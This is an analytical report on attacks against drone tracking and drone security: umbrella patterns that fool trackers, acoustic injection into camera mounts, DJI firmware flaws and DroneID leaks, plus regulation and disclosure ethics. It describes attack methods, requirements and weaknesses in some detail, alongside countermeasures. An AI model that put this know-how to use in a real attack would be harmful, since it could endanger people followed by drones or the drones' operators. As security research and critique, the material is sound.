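Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States online to test whether the umbrella would stand out. Participants first watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Afterward, 116 said they had not noticed anyone with an umbrella, 65 had noticed but paid little attention, and 19 had paid it special attention. Asked directly, 158 said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal.

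The participants then compared the attack umbrella with eight umbrellas sold in shops. About 13 per cent picked it as the most eye-catching, which put it joint third of the nine. The study gives two figures for the share who found the pattern suspicious, 5.9 per cent in the main text and 5 per cent (10 of 200) in an appendix.

The 5.9 per cent cannot come from 200 people, because that would be 11.8 of them. The main text also says that 78.6 per cent saw nothing abnormal in an umbrella on a dry day and that 26.7 per cent found none of the nine umbrellas suspicious. All three figures would fit a total of 187 people, with 11, 147 and 50 answers respectively. The percentages may come from an earlier or smaller set of responses. The difference is too small to change the result.

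The survey question is a larger problem. Participants chose the most suspicious umbrella, so one that seemed odd to many of them could still get few votes if another seemed odder. The video also showed somebody holding an umbrella in a crowd, whereas an attacker would point one at a drone and hide behind it. Participants might have answered differently if they had seen that.

An attacker also needs to fool anyone watching the drone's video more than bystanders. A viewer will see the person disappear behind an umbrella and the box shrink to a patch of it, and can press pause. The survey did not show this video to drone pilots. The attack is much more likely to go unnoticed when the drone's owner has stopped watching and is relying on the drone to follow.

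### What the university and the press reported

The public heard about the study mainly through a statement that UC Irvine (2026) issued on 25 February. The university describes the mechanism accurately and names the three drones correctly, but it gives no success rates, so a reader cannot tell that the Mini 4 Pro stayed out of net range in four of ten flights. It also omits that only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones.

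The university also describes FlyTrap as using a progressive strategy shortly after reporting the tests on commercial drones, so a reader would naturally assume that the umbrella in those tests used it. Xie calls for a rethink of such drones in public and in police work "if it's that easy to seize control" of one. That phrase overstates what the trials showed. The umbrella can make a drone come closer, but its holder cannot choose where else it goes, and the pilot can still take over.

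According to the university, the attack can work in a variety of weather and lighting conditions, but the study does not break down its results by weather or light. Xie and colleagues simulated changes in brightness and colour when computing the patterns, which is preparation for different conditions, not a test in them. Rain on the fabric, low sun behind the umbrella or dusk could all affect the attack, and the study reports no trials of any of these.

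News outlets repeated the claim, and one strengthened it. heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* reported that the scientists had demonstrated the effect under different weather and lighting conditions. It also reported that the umbrella draws drones down to ground level, though the Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre of the person. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* says the attack works "even in motion", but Xie and colleagues describe no separate trials with a person walking.

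Tom's Hardware also misread the study's abbreviations. TGT is the umbrella with a photo of the target, but the article describes it as an earlier technique called "Targeted Gradient Transfer". PDP is the progressive design, but the article calls it "physical distance pulling" and presents an older version of it as something that FlyTrap outperforms. In describing a demonstration on three commercial drones, the article also says that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. That happened with the progressive umbrellas on the researchers' own drone, and the umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had a different design.

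## A sound attack on the camera mount, tested in simulation and in flight

The umbrella made a drone misjudge how far away its subject was, but the drone kept following the same person. Li and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the University of Arizona, designed an attack called Banshee to make a drone follow somebody else. They presented it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco.

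The same team had already found that an unsteady camera helps an attacker. In *Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2025) used existing attacks on trackers to make a following drone switch to the wrong subject. They raised the success rate from 47 to 95 per cent by exploiting sensor errors and the instability of the camera mount, whereas in Banshee the attacker causes that instability.

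### From a false rotation to the wrong person

When sound makes the camera mount correct for a rotation that never happened, everything in the drone's picture shifts in the same direction, even though the people on the ground are walking as before.

Trackers rely on objects moving only slightly between frames. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 5 centimetres from one frame to the next. If the camera turns at 90 degrees a second, the view at a distance of 10 metres shifts by about half a metre in the same time, ten times as far. After two such frames, a second pedestrian a metre to one side of the first can appear where the tracker predicted the first would be.

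SORT, a multi-object tracker, predicts where each box will be and matches it to the detection that overlaps the prediction most, so it may now pick the wrong person. A Siamese tracker such as SiamRPN also compares appearance and should be able to tell the two people apart. But it searches only the area around its last box and lowers the scores of candidates far from the centre, so the real target may fall outside that area or score lower than the other person.

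Li and colleagues treat takeover and escape as the same technical event and did not test them separately. In a takeover, the drone switches from its owner to the attacker, and in an escape, it switches from a suspect to someone else. When a switch fails, the tracker sometimes loses everyone, which would help a suspect almost as much as a successful switch but would not let a thief take the drone.

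### Planning without the drone's video

The attacker cannot see the drone's video, so Li and colleagues predicted what it would show by measuring, before the attack, how an identical mount moved in response to sound. On an industrial drone's mount, one second of sound turned the camera about 36 degrees at full power and 16 degrees at half power, in whichever direction they chose. The results varied little between trials, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.7 degrees.

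During the attack, sensors on the ground located the drone and both people. A computer combined these positions with the direction of the mount to calculate where each person would appear in the drone's picture. It ran a stand-in tracker on the result and repeatedly worked out how to move the camera so that the stand-in's box would land on the decoy. Because nobody can predict a pedestrian's next steps exactly, it checked each plan against several paths the person might take.

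Some of this planning made the attack more successful. In simulated attacks on SORT and SiamRPN, Li and colleagues caused a switch in 72.9 per cent of runs with the full method, and in 50.3 per cent when they just swung the camera towards the decoy as fast as they could. Checking several paths instead of one added only 2.9 percentage points, though they call its contribution substantial.

### Results in simulation

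Li and colleagues simulated flights with Gazebo, a physics simulator for robots, and PX4, open-source autopilot software. They tested five trackers with two commercial camera mounts, one from the industrial drone and one from a mid-range consumer drone. For each pairing of tracker and mount, they planned 108 runs, half with pedestrians and half with cars, set in a factory, a city, a field and a raceway. The drone flew 10 metres above pedestrians and 25 metres above cars. The decoy was 1 to 2 metres from a pedestrian or in the next lane to a car.

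The researchers counted a switch if the box contained the centre of the decoy for at least ten frames in a row, about a third of a second, and stayed there until the end of the run. They counted a loss if the box overlapped neither the target nor the decoy, with no minimum time. A DJI drone may spend up to 10 seconds trying to find its subject again, so some of these losses might be temporary on a real product.

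The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a switch and in a loss, rounded to whole numbers.

| Tracker | No attack, calm | No attack, strong wind | Attack, industrial mount | Attack, consumer mount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 11 switch, 13 loss | 0 switch, 75 loss | 59 switch, 35 loss | 56 switch, 41 loss |
| UCMCTrack | 0, 0 | 6, 0 | 69, 24 | 61, 26 |
| KCF | 0, 0 | 18, 0 | 70, 24 | 72, 15 |
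| SiamRPN | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 83, 6 | 90, 3 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 93, 6 | 97, 3 |

Li and colleagues report that they corrupted the tracking in 93.6 per cent of runs, with the tracker switching targets in 75.0 per cent and losing its target in 18.6 per cent. But their published results for the ten combinations average 93.2 per cent. Two of those results are impossible with 108 runs (87.5 per cent of 108 is 94.5), so some runs are probably missing, though these discrepancies don't change the overall finding.

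Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) give higher figures for the simulation in a conference poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, with 98.3 per cent in the abstract and 96.1 per cent in the text. The full paper's figure is safer to use because it comes with the detailed results.

The runs without an attack show how much of the effect came from the sound. Li and colleagues call switching without an attack negligible, which is fair for three of the trackers, but SORT switched in 11 per cent of calm runs and KCF in 18 per cent of windy ones. SORT also lost its target in three quarters of the windy runs, so its losses under attack are weak evidence of an effect specific to sound. Its switches are much stronger evidence, because SORT never switched in the windy runs but did in more than half of the runs under attack.

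The results for the consumer mount are less certain than those for the industrial one, because Li and colleagues measured which sounds it responded to but chose the strength of its response themselves in the simulation.

### Trackers built for robustness

Two of the five trackers have features meant to make them more reliable. UCMCTrack follows objects by their motion, as SORT does, but also corrects for camera movement. DaSiamRPN is a version of SiamRPN designed to ignore objects that resemble the target. On each mount, these two trackers switched to the decoy more often than SORT and SiamRPN did.

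Li and colleagues explain that robust trackers keep following a corrupted track when a simpler tracker would drop it. This fits UCMCTrack, which lost its target less often than SORT but switched to the wrong person more often. It doesn't fit DaSiamRPN, which lost its target about as rarely as SiamRPN but switched more often and kept the right person less often.

The differences are also small, between 5 and 10 points, while the switch rates had standard deviations of 3.5 to 10.3 points across three sets of runs. The results better support the conclusion that the robust features did not help than that they made things worse. The gap between kinds of tracker is larger, with SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN switching in 83 to 97 per cent of runs and SORT and UCMCTrack in 56 to 69 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that trackers that recognise a person's appearance settle on the decoy, while those that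 cannot are more likely to end up on empty background.

They left out transformer trackers, saying these need too much computing power for a drone. That is questionable, since Xie and colleagues ran MixFormer, a transformer, on the small computer aboard their own drone. Transformer trackers also usually search near the last box, so they may well have the same weakness, but the simulation does not include them.

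Unlike the computed umbrella patterns, the attack lost only part of its strength when the attacker guessed the wrong tracker. When the attacker planned with a stand-in for SORT but the tracker was SiamRPN, the switch rate fell from 94.0 to 78.0 per cent. With the opposite mistake, the rate for SORT fell from 61.1 to 50.0 per cent. This makes sense because the attack exploits an assumption that both kinds of tracker share rather than the details of one network.

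### Altitude, frame rate and the decoy's position

The attack made the tracker switch pedestrian targets much less often when the drone flew at 20 metres instead of 10, but the tracker lost its target more often. People look smaller from higher up, which makes both the target and the decoy harder to track. Cars are bigger, and the attack still caused a switch in 78.9 per cent of runs with the drone 30 metres above them. Li and colleagues report runs without sound only for the standard altitudes, so the tracker might have lost some of the pedestrians at 20 metres even without the attack.

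Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames a second also made the attack less effective, mainly against trackers that use appearance. The camera turns just as fast, but the picture shifts only half as far between frames.

The decoy had to be close to the target and in the direction the sound moved the camera. The success rate against SiamRPN fell sharply as the distance between the two people grew from 1 to 3 metres, because the decoy left the area the tracker searches. The attack could make SORT switch to the decoy across wider gaps. Trackers that use appearance were much easier to deceive when the decoy looked identical to the target. Someone being followed across an empty field could therefore use the sound to make the drone lose them, but not to make it follow someone else.

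Li and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy, partly because the tracker's confidence stays about the same. A check on confidence would therefore probably not detect it. A pilot might notice it, because the camera turned by up to about 30 degrees on average in successful runs. If the picture covers 70 degrees from side to side, a 30-degree turn moves a person from the centre by about two fifths of the picture's width.

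### Trials on a bench and in the air

The real trials used the industrial drone, whose name Li and colleagues withheld at the manufacturer's request. They report an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent across 110 runs, counting both switches and losses. In 100 of those runs, the drone was standing on a platform about 1.5 metres high.

| Trial | Sound source | Runs | Switched | Lost | Kept the target |
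|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Attached to the camera mount | 50 | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| Bench | Loudspeaker about 10 cm below the mount | 50 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| In flight | Attached to the camera mount | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In a bench test, Li and colleagues fed the drone's video to the same five trackers, running on a separate computer. They ran each tracker ten times with each sound source, while two people who looked different stood or walked about 3 metres apart. DaSiamRPN switched targets in 19 of its 20 runs, but it could process only 7.5 frames a second on that computer. At that speed the picture shifts four times as far between frames as it does at 30 frames a second, which helps the attacker, so the result is not a fair test of DaSiamRPN.

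Only the flight trials tested the drone's own tracking software. The drone hovered about 5 metres up with the sound source and a motion sensor fixed to its camera mount. The built-in tracker switched to the other person in six of ten runs and lost both people in two. Six switches in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent, by the formula used for the commercial drones in the umbrella trials.

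These ten runs are the best evidence that sound can cause a target switch in a product on sale, but Li and colleagues report no flights with the same two people but without the sound, so the tracker's ordinary error rate in that scene is unknown. It was probably low, since the two people looked different and were 3 metres apart. The drone was also hovering, so the trials show the tracker's box moving to the wrong person but not the drone flying after that person, which a real takeover would also require.

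The attackers also knew a little about the drone. They had tried planning with stand-ins based on appearance and on motion, and chose appearance because it worked better on this model. A thief who bought the same camera mount but not the same drone would have to guess which to use.

### What the attacker would need

In the main setting, the attacker must have studied an identical camera mount and must know where the drone, the target and the decoy are at every moment. Commercial drones are easy to buy, so an identical mount is fairly easy to get. Tracking the positions live is harder, because the attacker must keep all three in view with lidar, radar or cameras while also controlling the sound.

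The most demanding requirement of the attack is attaching a device to the drone. A person who can handle a drone unobserved can also steal or break it, which is simpler than making it switch targets later. The hidden device makes most sense for someone who wants a particular police or border drone to fail at a particular time without anyone suspecting sabotage.

Li and colleagues also assumed that no one else was nearby, and say that reliably choosing one person among several is an unsolved problem. This matters more for a takeover than for an escape, because a thief needs the drone to follow one particular person, while a suspect only needs it to follow someone else. A crowded street might even make escape easier, though nobody has tested that.

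The bench trials with the loudspeaker tested an attack in which nothing is attached to the drone. A camera below the drone watched the mount, so no motion sensor had to be attached either. The attack worked as well as it did with the attached device, and Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need physical access. On the project's web page, they call these trials "remote", but the loudspeaker was about 10 centimetres from a drone that was not flying, and the effect depends strongly on loudness.

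Li and colleagues showed that the device need not touch the mount. But at 5 metres, the height of the drone in the flight trials, sound pressure falls to a fiftieth of its value at 10 centimetres. To compensate, the loudspeaker would have to produce fifty times the pressure, which takes 2,500 times the power. It would also have to stay aimed at a moving aircraft with running propellers. Li and colleagues cite earlier acoustic attacks from up to 7.6 metres and suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could reach beyond 100 metres, but they tested neither.

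The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but published some reservations with it. They noted that the attack might depend on the particular hardware, since it is not clear that every mount has one direction in which sound easily moves it. The two mounts in the study responded differently, with sound swinging the industrial drone's camera mainly from side to side and the consumer drone's mainly up and down. The reviewers also noted that Li and colleagues had not fully explained whether rapid shaking or gradual drift of the camera confuses the tracker more, and that the flights covered only a few controlled situations.

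### Countermeasures the researchers discuss

Most of the countermeasures Li and colleagues discuss would require new hardware. They suggest better filtering, shielding (which would add weight and cost), and sampling the gyroscope at irregular intervals, which would make a fast vibration less likely to register as a slow rotation. Owners cannot change the filtering or sampling of a mount they already have.

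Software is easier to change, but many existing software defences do not suit a camera mount. Digital image stabilisation corrects small shakes, but Banshee turns the camera too far for it. Neural networks that clean up gyroscope readings are too slow for a mount, which must react at once. Some detectors use the physics of flight to predict what a drone's motion sensors should read, but a mount's movement is harder to predict because of friction and complicated control software.

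The most promising defense is to compare the gyroscope's readings with the video. Suppose the sound adds a false rotation of 20 degrees a second to the right. The motors turn the camera left at 20 degrees a second, and the two cancel out, so the gyroscope reads close to zero while the background in the video is moving. Software can estimate the camera's real movement from the background, a technique called visual odometry, and treat a lasting mismatch as a sign of an attack. The drone already has everything this needs, so a manufacturer could add it in an update.

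Li and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could also falsify the video so that the two agree. That would be much harder, because the attacker would have to fake the movement of the whole background. Computing power is a more practical problem, since the drone would have to run the check alongside its tracker.

They also say that correcting for camera movement inside the tracker can reduce successful attacks, especially by making the tracker lose its target instead of switching to another. In their own simulation, however, UCMCTrack, which makes such a correction, switched targets more often than SORT and lost its target less often.

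Once a drone detects an attack, it could hover, land, or limit how fast the camera mount turns. Limiting the speed lowered the attack's success rate in simulation, but a slower mount also has more trouble keeping up with a subject who runs or turns suddenly. If the drone stops following whenever it detects the sound, a suspect could escape by playing the sound, without using a decoy.

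## Inspection of firmware, radio links and data

The researchers who developed the umbrella and sound attacks tested commercial drones without seeing their software. Others take a drone apart, read its software, send it unexpected messages and record what it transmits. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023), Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues did all of this to drones from DJI, which had about 94 per cent of the consumer market in 2021. They examined the Mini 2, Mavic Air 2, Mavic 2 Pro and Mavic 3, and a remote control that three of these models share.

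### Reading the firmware

DJI encrypts its firmware so that outsiders cannot read it, and signs it so that a drone can reject altered files. Members of a community that studies DJI drones had already leaked some of the encryption keys. Schiller and colleagues confirmed that the keys worked, then read the code to learn how a drone starts up and how its parts communicate.

Researchers found a way around the signature check on the radio software in some DJI models. The chip that handles the radio link checks its main software and then loads small configuration files that can change that software in memory. DJI had neither signed nor encrypted these files, so someone holding the drone or its remote control could supply their own file and change the software after it had passed the check. DJI rated this flaw critical.

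### Sending messages until something breaks

The researchers never had the complete firmware, so they also used fuzzing, which means sending a device huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for faults. The parts of a DJI drone exchange short messages in the company's own format. Each message ends in a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message and used to detect errors. A drone would discard random bytes at once, so the researchers' program built messages with the right format and a correct checksum, and put random values only in the data field.

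The program sent about 7.8 million commands at roughly 400 a second, too fast to wait for replies, so when a drone crashed, any of the last 5,000 commands could have caused it. The program then resent half of them, kept whichever half contained the cause, and repeated the halving until one command was left, which takes about 13 rounds.

Some faults cause no crash, so a second program operated DJI's phone app to check for changed settings. In one run, the name of a drone's Wi-Fi network changed to random characters. The drone was inserting the name into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could use the name to run commands on the drone.

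Fuzzing finds only the faults that the tester can observe. The Mavic 2 Pro uses an older app, and the researchers tested it without the app check. They found flaws in the other four devices but none in this one, which may be partly because the test was lighter. Logic flaws, where the software runs normally but follows a bad rule, are even harder to notice. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) works towards finding them automatically in open-source autopilots.

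### Sixteen flaws and how serious they were

Schiller and colleagues report 16 flaws, 14 of which an attacker could trigger remotely. The table groups them by effect and gives DJI's severity ratings.

| What an attacker could do | Flaws | DJI's rating | Possible through the pilot's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the radio chip's software despite the signature | 1 | Critical | No |
| Crash the drone's software | 12 | 9 medium, 3 low | Yes |
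| Run commands on the drone | 2 | Medium | One of the two |
| Change the drone's serial number | 1 | Medium | Yes |

The researchers describe several of their findings as critical, but DJI rated only one that way. DJI's scale seems lenient for the software crashes, which just restart a drone on the ground but make it fall in flight.

"Remotely" here means through the pilot's phone, which is plugged into the remote control during normal flight. The remote control relays messages from the phone to the drone, so an attacker can send the harmful command this way only after taking over the phone, and cannot do it with just a radio. DJI distributed its Android app through its own website instead of Google's store, so users had to allow installations from outside the store. That makes it somewhat easier to trick a pilot into installing something malicious.

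DJI fixed all the flaws after the researchers reported them, and the researchers thanked the company for acting quickly. The fixes protect only drones whose owners install them.

### What an intruder could learn about tracking

Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could extract a commercial drone's tracker and so gain white-box knowledge of it. The DJI study makes this more plausible but does not establish it. Two of the flaws gave the researchers deep access to a drone's system, from which an intruder might be able to copy files. But the researchers do not report extracting a tracker, and DJI uses different encryption keys for different parts of its firmware. An attacker would also have to convert the extracted file into a form that can be used to compute patterns.

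Accessing a drone's data requires less skill than extracting its tracker, and on cheap drones it may require very little. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), a study of three drones from the budget brand Holy Stone, cites earlier research on the brand that found unencrypted command channels and exposed video streams. If a video stream is unencrypted, someone within radio range might see whom the drone is following. DJI states that it encrypts its video and control links.

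### A broadcast that gives away the pilot

DJI drones also transmit a signal called DroneID, meant to let police and the operators of sites such as airports locate a drone and its pilot. DJI sold a receiver for it, called AeroScope. The company twice told journalists that the signal was encrypted, but later withdrew the claim. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) described a working detector built from low-cost radio hardware.

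Schiller and colleagues recorded the signal with a general-purpose radio receiver. This gave them only a stream of bits, so they used the firmware to work out which bits meant what. The drone repeats the message every 0.64 seconds. It contains the drone's serial number, position, height and speed, the home point to which the drone returns, and the position of the pilot's phone.

One message is enough to locate the pilot. The researchers' receiver decoded about 37 per cent of the messages, or roughly one every two seconds, which is enough to reconstruct a flight path. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, Schiller concluded that practically anyone could read the locations with relatively simple methods. However, the prototype worked only within about 10 metres. The team had not tried to extend the range, and DJI's radio link reaches about 15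 kilometres, so a better receiver would probably work from much farther away.

The pilot's position was also easy to fake, because it comes from the phone and the drone did not check it against anything else. In one message that the researchers published, the drone is flying in Bochum while its pilot appears to be in Saint-Tropez, about 900 kilometres away. A check against the range of the radio link would expose that fake position, but not one 200 metres from the true position. The home point in the same message was still correct, so police who knew of the trick could at least have gone to where the drone took off.

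One flaw let a pilot change the drone's serial number and so hide its identity. An undocumented command also replaced values in the broadcast with the word "fake", a problem DJI said it had fixed in its latest model. The 16 flaws do not include the lack of encryption or the missing check on the phone's position, so both problems may remain despite the statement that DJI fixed all the bugs.

### Accountability and the pilot's privacy

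European and US rules on remote identification, usually called Remote ID, rest on two compatible standards, which Schiller and colleagues examined in draft. Both standards require a drone to broadcast its identification number, its path and its pilot's location unencrypted over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Any compatible phone can receive the signal, though at a much shorter range than an AeroScope receiver.

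The range should be enough for someone being followed, because consumer drones usually stay close to their subject. That person could look up the pilot's location, which they could not tell from seeing the drone. If the location were encrypted, they would need help from someone with the key, and a stalker might be gone before the police arrived.

The same openness exposes pilots who have done nothing wrong. A photographer alone in a park broadcasts their location to potential robbers, and police flying a surveillance drone broadcast theirs to the people they are watching. Schiller and colleagues note that regulators judged safety to outweigh this risk, but they criticize DJI for not telling pilots clearly what their drones were transmitting.

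The broadcast's value for public safety also depends on pilots' cooperation. Ordinary hobbyists leave it on, but someone planning a crime has a reason to falsify it or turn it off. Schiller and colleagues believed that others could forge a drone's DroneID broadcast, but they did not test this. A digital signature on each message would make such forgery harder. It would not expose a false position from the pilot's own phone, because a signature proves who sent a message, not whether its contents are true.

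### Messages between drones and ground stations

Many drones not made by DJI use MAVLink, an open format for messages between a drone and its ground station, the computer an operator uses to plan and monitor flights. The two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use MAVLink, as do some commercial and military drones. The current version lets the sender sign each message, but signing is optional and doesn't encrypt the contents.

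Missing authentication in drone links is an old problem. In 2015 the researcher Petrovsky demonstrated attacks in which malicious software on a ground station's computer intercepted and altered the data passing between the station and the drone. According to Security Affairs' *Hacking drones by exploiting design flaws*, he stressed that he had exploited the design, not a programming error. He recommended authentication, encryption and firmware that checks itself when it starts.

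*Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by security researcher Nick Aleks, *Infected Drones: How Compromised Autonomous Systems Pwn Ground Control Stations* ("pwn" is slang for taking control). In the attack Aleks describes, an attacker infects one drone, then uses its existing connection to reach the ground station or other drones in the fleet, which already trust it to some degree. Aleks also disclosed vulnerabilities in MAVLink. Laskov's summary gives no software versions or success rates, so it supports the idea as a route of attack but not an estimate of how often it would work.

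An infected drone could in principle attack its ground station, which has to read whatever its drones send. If the code that reads the messages contains an error, a malicious message could do damage. Signing the messages would not help, because an infected drone would sign them with a valid key. The ground station would have to treat messages from its own drones as untrusted and check them before use. An operator could also limit the damage by keeping the ground station off the network that stores recordings.

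A ground station is a more valuable target than one drone, since an intruder there could see the video from every drone it controls. If the station also supplies the position of the person to follow, as in modes that follow a phone, the intruder could make a drone follow someone else without spoofing any camera. An attacker who captured a drone with a net could get this access only if the owner recovered the drone and reconnected it to the station.

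### Live police video on the open internet

In mid-June 2026, security researchers Sam Curry and Maik Robert found a public web link to live video from five of the San Francisco Police Department's Skydio drones. *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they could watch for about two days. The video included arrests, searches and vehicle stops, and showed the faces of bystanders. Curry and Robert told Skydio, which quickly disabled access. WIRED broke the story on 13 July.

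The link to the San Francisco police drone livestreams had been open for about six months to anyone who had the address, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the stream carried thermal video, live location data, and the names and e-mail addresses of six police pilots. The e-mail addresses would help an attacker send a pilot a convincing malicious message, which is one way to take over a phone or a ground station.

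The two researchers recorded 48 hours of the stream. An analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) watched the more than three hours of flight video in it and called the drones a very powerful surveillance technology. The amount of such video is growing. By July 2026, San Francisco's police drones had flown more that year than in all of 2025, according to the public broadcaster KQED (2026).

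One of the main obstacles to evading a drone with the sound and umbrella attacks is that the attacker cannot see the drone's video. Access to a live feed removes this obstacle. A suspect with the San Francisco link could have watched the drone's video. If a feed also shows the tracker's box, an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

Ordinary security measures, such as requiring a login to open the link, would have prevented the exposure. If the link had expired at the end of each operation, the exposure would have lasted hours instead of months. With a record of who had opened the link, the department could also have checked whether anyone else had been watching.

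### The case against foreign-made drones

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, added foreign-made drones and their main components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. In *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*, Thubron quotes the agency as saying that such drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations". The FCC relied on a Pentagon determination. The Pentagon has also put DJI on a separate list of companies it says support the Chinese military.

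DJI replied that the government had never released the information behind the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026) reports that DJI sued in February 2026, arguing that the FCC skipped required procedures, exceeded its legal powers and denied the company due process. The FCC answered that the law left it no choice. DJI says it has long asked for an independent review of its products. Congress had allowed a year for a national security agency to review them, but none did, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI sues the FCC over its prohibition on importing new foreign-made drones*.

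An appeals court has since criticised the secrecy in the Pentagon case. On 14 August it ordered a lower court to look again at DJI's listing and found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). The court rejected DJI's due-process argument, according to *Pentagon Faces Court Again Over Classified Evidence* (2026), an article in OK! Magazine, which is a celebrity magazine and not a strong source on law. DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence.

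#### What outside inspection can settle

Schiller and colleagues found serious flaws in DJI's products and a false public claim about encryption, but their study covers the drones, the remote control and the radio signals, not what DJI's servers receive. In 2020 the security company Synacktiv examined the DJI Go 4 app and criticised an updater that could install new versions without going through Google's store. DJI said the updater helped it enforce no-fly zones. Google's store stopped listing the app in 2021, without an official explanation. This evidence neither shows that DJI passes data to the Chinese government nor rules it out.

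The best argument for judging drones by their country of origin is that a manufacturer can change the software the day after an inspection. However good the audit, a buyer still has to trust whoever sends the updates, and a government can put pressure on companies within its borders.

However, a rule based on where drones are made doesn't address the failures that have come to light. The San Francisco video came from an American company's drones, and a badly secured link would leak video from any make. Testing all drones for encryption, signed updates and control of access to video would address such failures more directly. The classified evidence might justify the stricter rule, but the public can't judge whether it does.

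#### What the rules now prevent

| Measure | Effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List entry | New foreign-made models cannot get the approval needed for sale | In force since December 2025 |
| FCC rule on components | No approval for devices containing certain electronics from companies named on the list | In force since 13 October 2026 |
| FCC proposal of 17 July 2026 | Would stop the import and sale of already approved drones from nine companies | Not final |
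| Pentagon list | Defence Department cannot contract with DJI; a wider ban on buying through others follows in 2027 | In force, under court review |

Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones* describes exceptions to the Covered List entry. The entry does not cover toys under 150 grams that meet further limits. Drones that the Pentagon has cleared or that count as domestic products are exempt until January 2028. Other manufacturers can apply for conditional approval if they commit to moving production to the United States.

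None of the measures makes it illegal to fly a drone that someone already owns. *Rupprecht Law* (2026), in sUAS News, stresses this about the July proposal. In November 2026, Digital Camera World's *Democrats trounce Trump; will it save DJI drones for Americans?* noted that Americans could still buy most of the camera drones the publication recommends. *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026) reports that on 17 November the Pentagon opposed requests from DJI and Autel, another Chinese manufacturer, for the FCC to reconsider its ban.

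DJI drones will therefore keep flying in the United States for years, and their safety will depend on updates. The October rules also tighten the procedure for modifying approved devices, and Holland & Knight warns in *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) that they could affect product support. If the rules delayed security fixes, owners would fly for longer with known flaws like those Schiller and colleagues found.

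## How researchers test and disclose without causing harm

DJI fixed vulnerabilities in 2023 because outside researchers attacked its products and reported what they found. Researchers who test drones this way have to avoid hurting anyone during the tests. They then have to decide how much to tell the manufacturer and the public, since others could copy the attack.

### Keeping the test away from other people

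Tests with false satellite signals need the most isolation, because a signal that escapes can reach phones, cars and aircraft. The University of Texas team used a missile range in the desert, and Sathaye and colleagues used a closed chamber. In a small chamber, researchers can see whether a drone accepts a false position and starts to move, but not where it would be after half a kilometre.

In the umbrella trials, the danger to the person holding the umbrella grew with the drone's weight. A DJI Neo weighs about 135 grams and carries about 1.7 joules of energy at 5 metres per second, while a home-built drone weighing 2 kilograms would carry 25 joules at that speed. It therefore made sense for Xie and colleagues to carry their own drone by hand and fly only the light commercial ones.

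A tether would have been a compromise between free flight and carrying the drone by hand. A line anchored behind the drone could stop it a metre or two short of the umbrella. The line could stay slack for most of the approach, so the drone would still move as it does in free flight, which it can't do when carried. The line would disturb the motion sensors only when it pulled taut at the very end.

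Li and colleagues flew one drone at low altitude in a confined area, under supervision. They write that these precautions ensured no risk to bystanders, property or other aircraft. Every outdoor flight carries some risk, though a drone hovering 5 metres above a cleared area poses almost none.

### Consent and ethics review

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that examine research on people before it starts. Xie and colleagues consulted theirs twice. The people in their videos were researchers with obscured faces, and the board's officers confirmed that this did not count as research on human subjects. The umbrella survey fell into an exempt category because it was anonymous and posed no physical or psychological risk.

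Both decisions concerned information about people. The team's ethics statement covers disclosure, the videos and the survey, but not the safety of the person holding the umbrella, who was the most likely to get hurt. That person was presumably a member of the team who knew what to expect. Even so, a written flight plan with a minimum distance, eye protection and a pilot ready to stop the drone would address the danger better than a privacy review. Li and colleagues describe their flight precautions but don't mention a review board or consent, although two people stood or walked in front of the camera in the real trials.

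Consent also has to cover what happens to the recordings. The *FlyTrap Dataset* (2025), 16.9 gigabytes of material collected in 2024, has been open to anyone since 20 August 2025. A participant who changes their mind can ask the university to take a video down, but cannot ask the strangers who have already downloaded it to delete their copies.

### Naming the product or withholding it

Both teams told the manufacturers first. Xie and colleagues say they informed DJI and HoverAir before any public release. If that includes the release of their dataset, the companies knew at least six months before the conference talk in February 2026. Xie's team then named all three models. Li and colleagues told the maker of the industrial drone they tested, withheld its name at the maker's request, and say they will release full details only after mitigations are available.

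| Who is affected | If researchers name the product | If they withhold the name |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Can check whether their model is affected and watch it more closely | Cannot tell whether the warning applies to them |
| Rival makers | Learn which products failed, and can use it in their marketing | Learn only that similar designs may be weak |
| Attackers | Learn which models are worth attacking | Have to find a vulnerable model themselves |
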